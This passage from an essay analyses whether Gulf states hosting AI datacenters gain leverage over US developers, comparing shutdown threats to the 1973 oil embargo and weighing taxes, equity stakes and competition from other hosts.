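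His scenario depends on one site being indispensable at the critical moment. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would not be indispensable, since they would make up an estimated 3.5 percent of OpenAI's compute. Developers have so far put their largest training sites in the United States, which is roughly what he recommended. He would have more reason to worry about a finished 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, especially if domestic opposition had stopped comparable projects in the United States.

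### Compute and the oil embargo

The Carnegie comparison between hosts and OPEC members has a precedent involving the same two countries. In October 1973 Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and other Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war, and cut their total output. The economist James Hamilton put the fall in Arab production by November at about 7.5 percent of world output. The price of oil nearly quadrupled within months, so losing a single-digit share of supply was evidently enough to do enormous harm.

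A shortage of compute would be at least as hard to absorb quickly as a shortage of oil. But a host is in a weaker position than the oil producers were, partly because it needs its customers' chips.

During the 1973 embargo, oil producers gained more from higher prices on the oil they still sold than they lost on the oil they withheld. A host that disconnects OpenAI would lose the rent, and it would gain from higher compute prices only if it had other compute to sell. G42 rents out some of its own compute, which would make up part of the loss if the shutdown was large enough to raise the world price.

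Even with their advantages, the oil producers got only part of what they wanted. The United States helped arrange an Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal, but Israel kept most of the territory it had taken in 1967, and the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. The threat had been very effective, but importing countries then prepared for another one. They set up the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and looked for oil elsewhere.

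Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to work with Gulf governments as part of a wider network that includes Canada, northern Europe, India and Australia, so that no single host matters too much. They also doubt that the Gulf could supply most of the world's compute, and the electricity figures support them. If AI datacenters draw 100 gigawatts by 2030, they will use about 876 terawatt-hours a year, while all the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's planned 6 gigawatts would use about 96 terawatt-hours a year, or 12 percent of the Gulf's 2023 generation. It is therefore physically plausible for the Gulf to host a single-digit share of world compute, but not to dominate it.

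### The argument for building there

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI when the Gulf deals were made, thought refusing the deals was more dangerous than making them. He wanted American chips and software to become the world's standard. He argued that if Washington turned away rich and willing buyers, they would go to Huawei, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence. He thought diversion of the chips was easy to prevent, because AI servers are heavy racks that an inspector can count.

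This argument has some merit on custody, because a Gulf datacenter full of Huawei chips would give Washington nothing to withhold, whereas one full of Nvidia chips keeps the host dependent on the next delivery. Each side can use the site to threaten the other, but the American threat is probably stronger for as long as better chips keep arriving. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) shows why Sacks worried about China. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building telecoms networks and datacenters in the region, and much of that equipment is still running.

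But Sacks's case assumes that the host wants the next chip delivery more than anything it could get by acting now. It also assumes that China is a realistic alternative supplier, which would make the host less dependent on Nvidia than the first assumption requires. At present Huawei seems unable to supply enough chips, since Chinese AI chips are scarce even in China. If so, the Gulf states had no other supplier in 2025, and Washington could have asked them for more, including a promise to keep the power on.

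US domestic politics has recently strengthened his case. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, describes Silicon Valley as exploring ways to move some of its compute offshore, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing to receive it. Trump wants to keep the sites in the US despite the opposition there, and tells communities to ask the builders for money.

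### What Gulf governments hope to gain

Gulf officials talk about hosting as a way to become valuable to others, not to threaten them. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that Washington now values the region for more than its oil, shipping lanes and military bases, because Gulf states are becoming partners in AI's physical infrastructure. Tareq Amin has said he wants Humain to be the world's third-largest AI provider, after the United States and China.

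In the Washington Examiner article *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer says the UAE also wants to produce compute and be the place where its whole region rents it. He calls this the most ambitious bet the UAE has ever made and "the one most likely to fail".

If the bet succeeds, the UAE may gain more leverage over those regional customers than over OpenAI. A ministry in a poorer country that ran its services from Abu Dhabi would have few alternatives and could not retaliate by withholding chips. This follows from the same reasoning about outside options, but it is a guess because the market barely exists yet.

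Writers on middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier AI developer, want hosting to secure access to the best AI, which they fear the leading countries will one day keep to themselves. For example, a LessWrong essay proposed trading secure datacenters for guaranteed access to frontier models. Custody could help enforce that trade, because the host could close the site if the United States broke its promise.

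The site would work as security only while the leader valued it more than keeping the model to itself. Suppose losing the site would cost the American side $12 billion a year. If exclusive use of the newest model were worth $5 billion a year, the Americans would keep their promise to share it. If exclusive use were worth $50 billion, they would break the promise and accept the loss of the site. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The promise matters most to the host when the models are most powerful, which is also when the leader would gain most by breaking it.

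The Week points to strong, cheap Chinese open-source models, which Gulf companies can run without American permission. Having this fallback would make a loss of access less threatening to the host and slightly improve its position in any such dispute.

### Could custody secure a lasting share of AI's gains?

A host can already take a share of AI's income through ordinary taxes. If the whole 5-gigawatt campus earned what the Carnegie model assumes, it would bring in about $10 billion a month, and a 5 percent levy on that revenue would raise $6 billion a year, or around 1 percent of the UAE's economic output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such tax revenue could become important if AI moves income from workers to companies, because countries that host none of the industry will have little of that income to tax. To get much more, the UAE would have to threaten a shutdown, and several things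 would limit how long that threat worked.

First, a fixed amount of compute soon becomes a small share of a growing fleet. If Stargate UAE's full gigawatt were running now, it would be about 18 percent of OpenAI's estimated compute. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity every year, that share would fall to 6 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. To keep its share, the UAE would have to host 3 gigawatts after one year and 9 after two, and 9 gigawatts is more than the planned campus. That growth can't last long, since OpenAI alone would have over 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. But even if the fleet only doubled each year, the host's share would halve annually unless it kept receiving new machines, and a host that made threats would probably not receive them.

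A developer that gives in to a shutdown threat can also build a replacement site while it pays the host. In the earlier invented example, the threat was worth $0.4 billion a month to a host that faced no embargo. If the developer started building in Texas the week it gave in and left when the new site opened two years later, the host would collect $9.6 billion and be left with an empty building. That is a lot of money for one threat, but the payments would stop when the developer left, and the host would get no share of later gains from AI.

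Better software weakens a host's threat to deny compute more clearly than it weakens the temptation to seize the machines. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, work that takes a gigawatt today would need only 125 megawatts in two years, so a developer could more easily fit it somewhere else. But developers tend to use such savings for harder work, so losing the gigawatt would still hurt them. The improvements also help a host that has seized the machines, provided it can get the newer software. Until an old chip breaks, it becomes more useful as better open-weight models are released.

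Competition from other hosts limits what a Gulf government can ask before construction. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, so each of those three must already be within about 9 percent of the UAE in lifetime value. India has offered datacenter operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million. If the war in the Gulf continued for a long time, the model would rank the UAE sixth of the ten countries, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

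Hosts could try to set terms together, as OPEC's members do, but a country that stayed out of the cartel could take its business. Any country with spare electricity could also become a host within a few years, whereas oil can be produced only where there are deposits.

A serious threat might also bring a military response. During the 1973 embargo, British intelligence concluded that the United States might send airborne troops to seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi, according to a memo released 30 years later. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said in an interview published in January 1975 that he would not rule out force if there were "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world". The United States didn't invade, and the embargo had ended long before he said this.

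Force would be of little use against a host that had only switched off the power. Troops could capture the site, but they would then have to guard a substation, a fuel supply and a cable route in a hostile country, and the machines might not survive the fighting. If the host had instead seized the machines and was running powerful AI on them, the United States could destroy the site, which Iranian drones have shown does not take much. The developer would lose its compute permanently, but it would have lost it anyway. The more dangerous the AI became, the more likely Washington would be to destroy the site, so the host would be in the most danger in the situation that most worries Amodei and Aschenbrenner.

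American forces are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Abu Dhabi campus. Their presence makes an attack easier, but the UAE can ask them to leave. While the United States is fighting Iran, permission to use the base is probably worth more to Washington than 200 megawatts of compute, and the Emirati government can use that permission to apply pressure without interfering with a datacenter.

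A country that wanted a lasting share of AI's gains could instead buy stakes in AI companies. MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A 1 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $10 billion, slightly more than the two years of payments in the example, and it would keep its value even if the company moved all its machines to the United States. The US government could freeze the stake during a dispute, as it froze Iran's assets, but the UAE could profit from the stake without starting a dispute.
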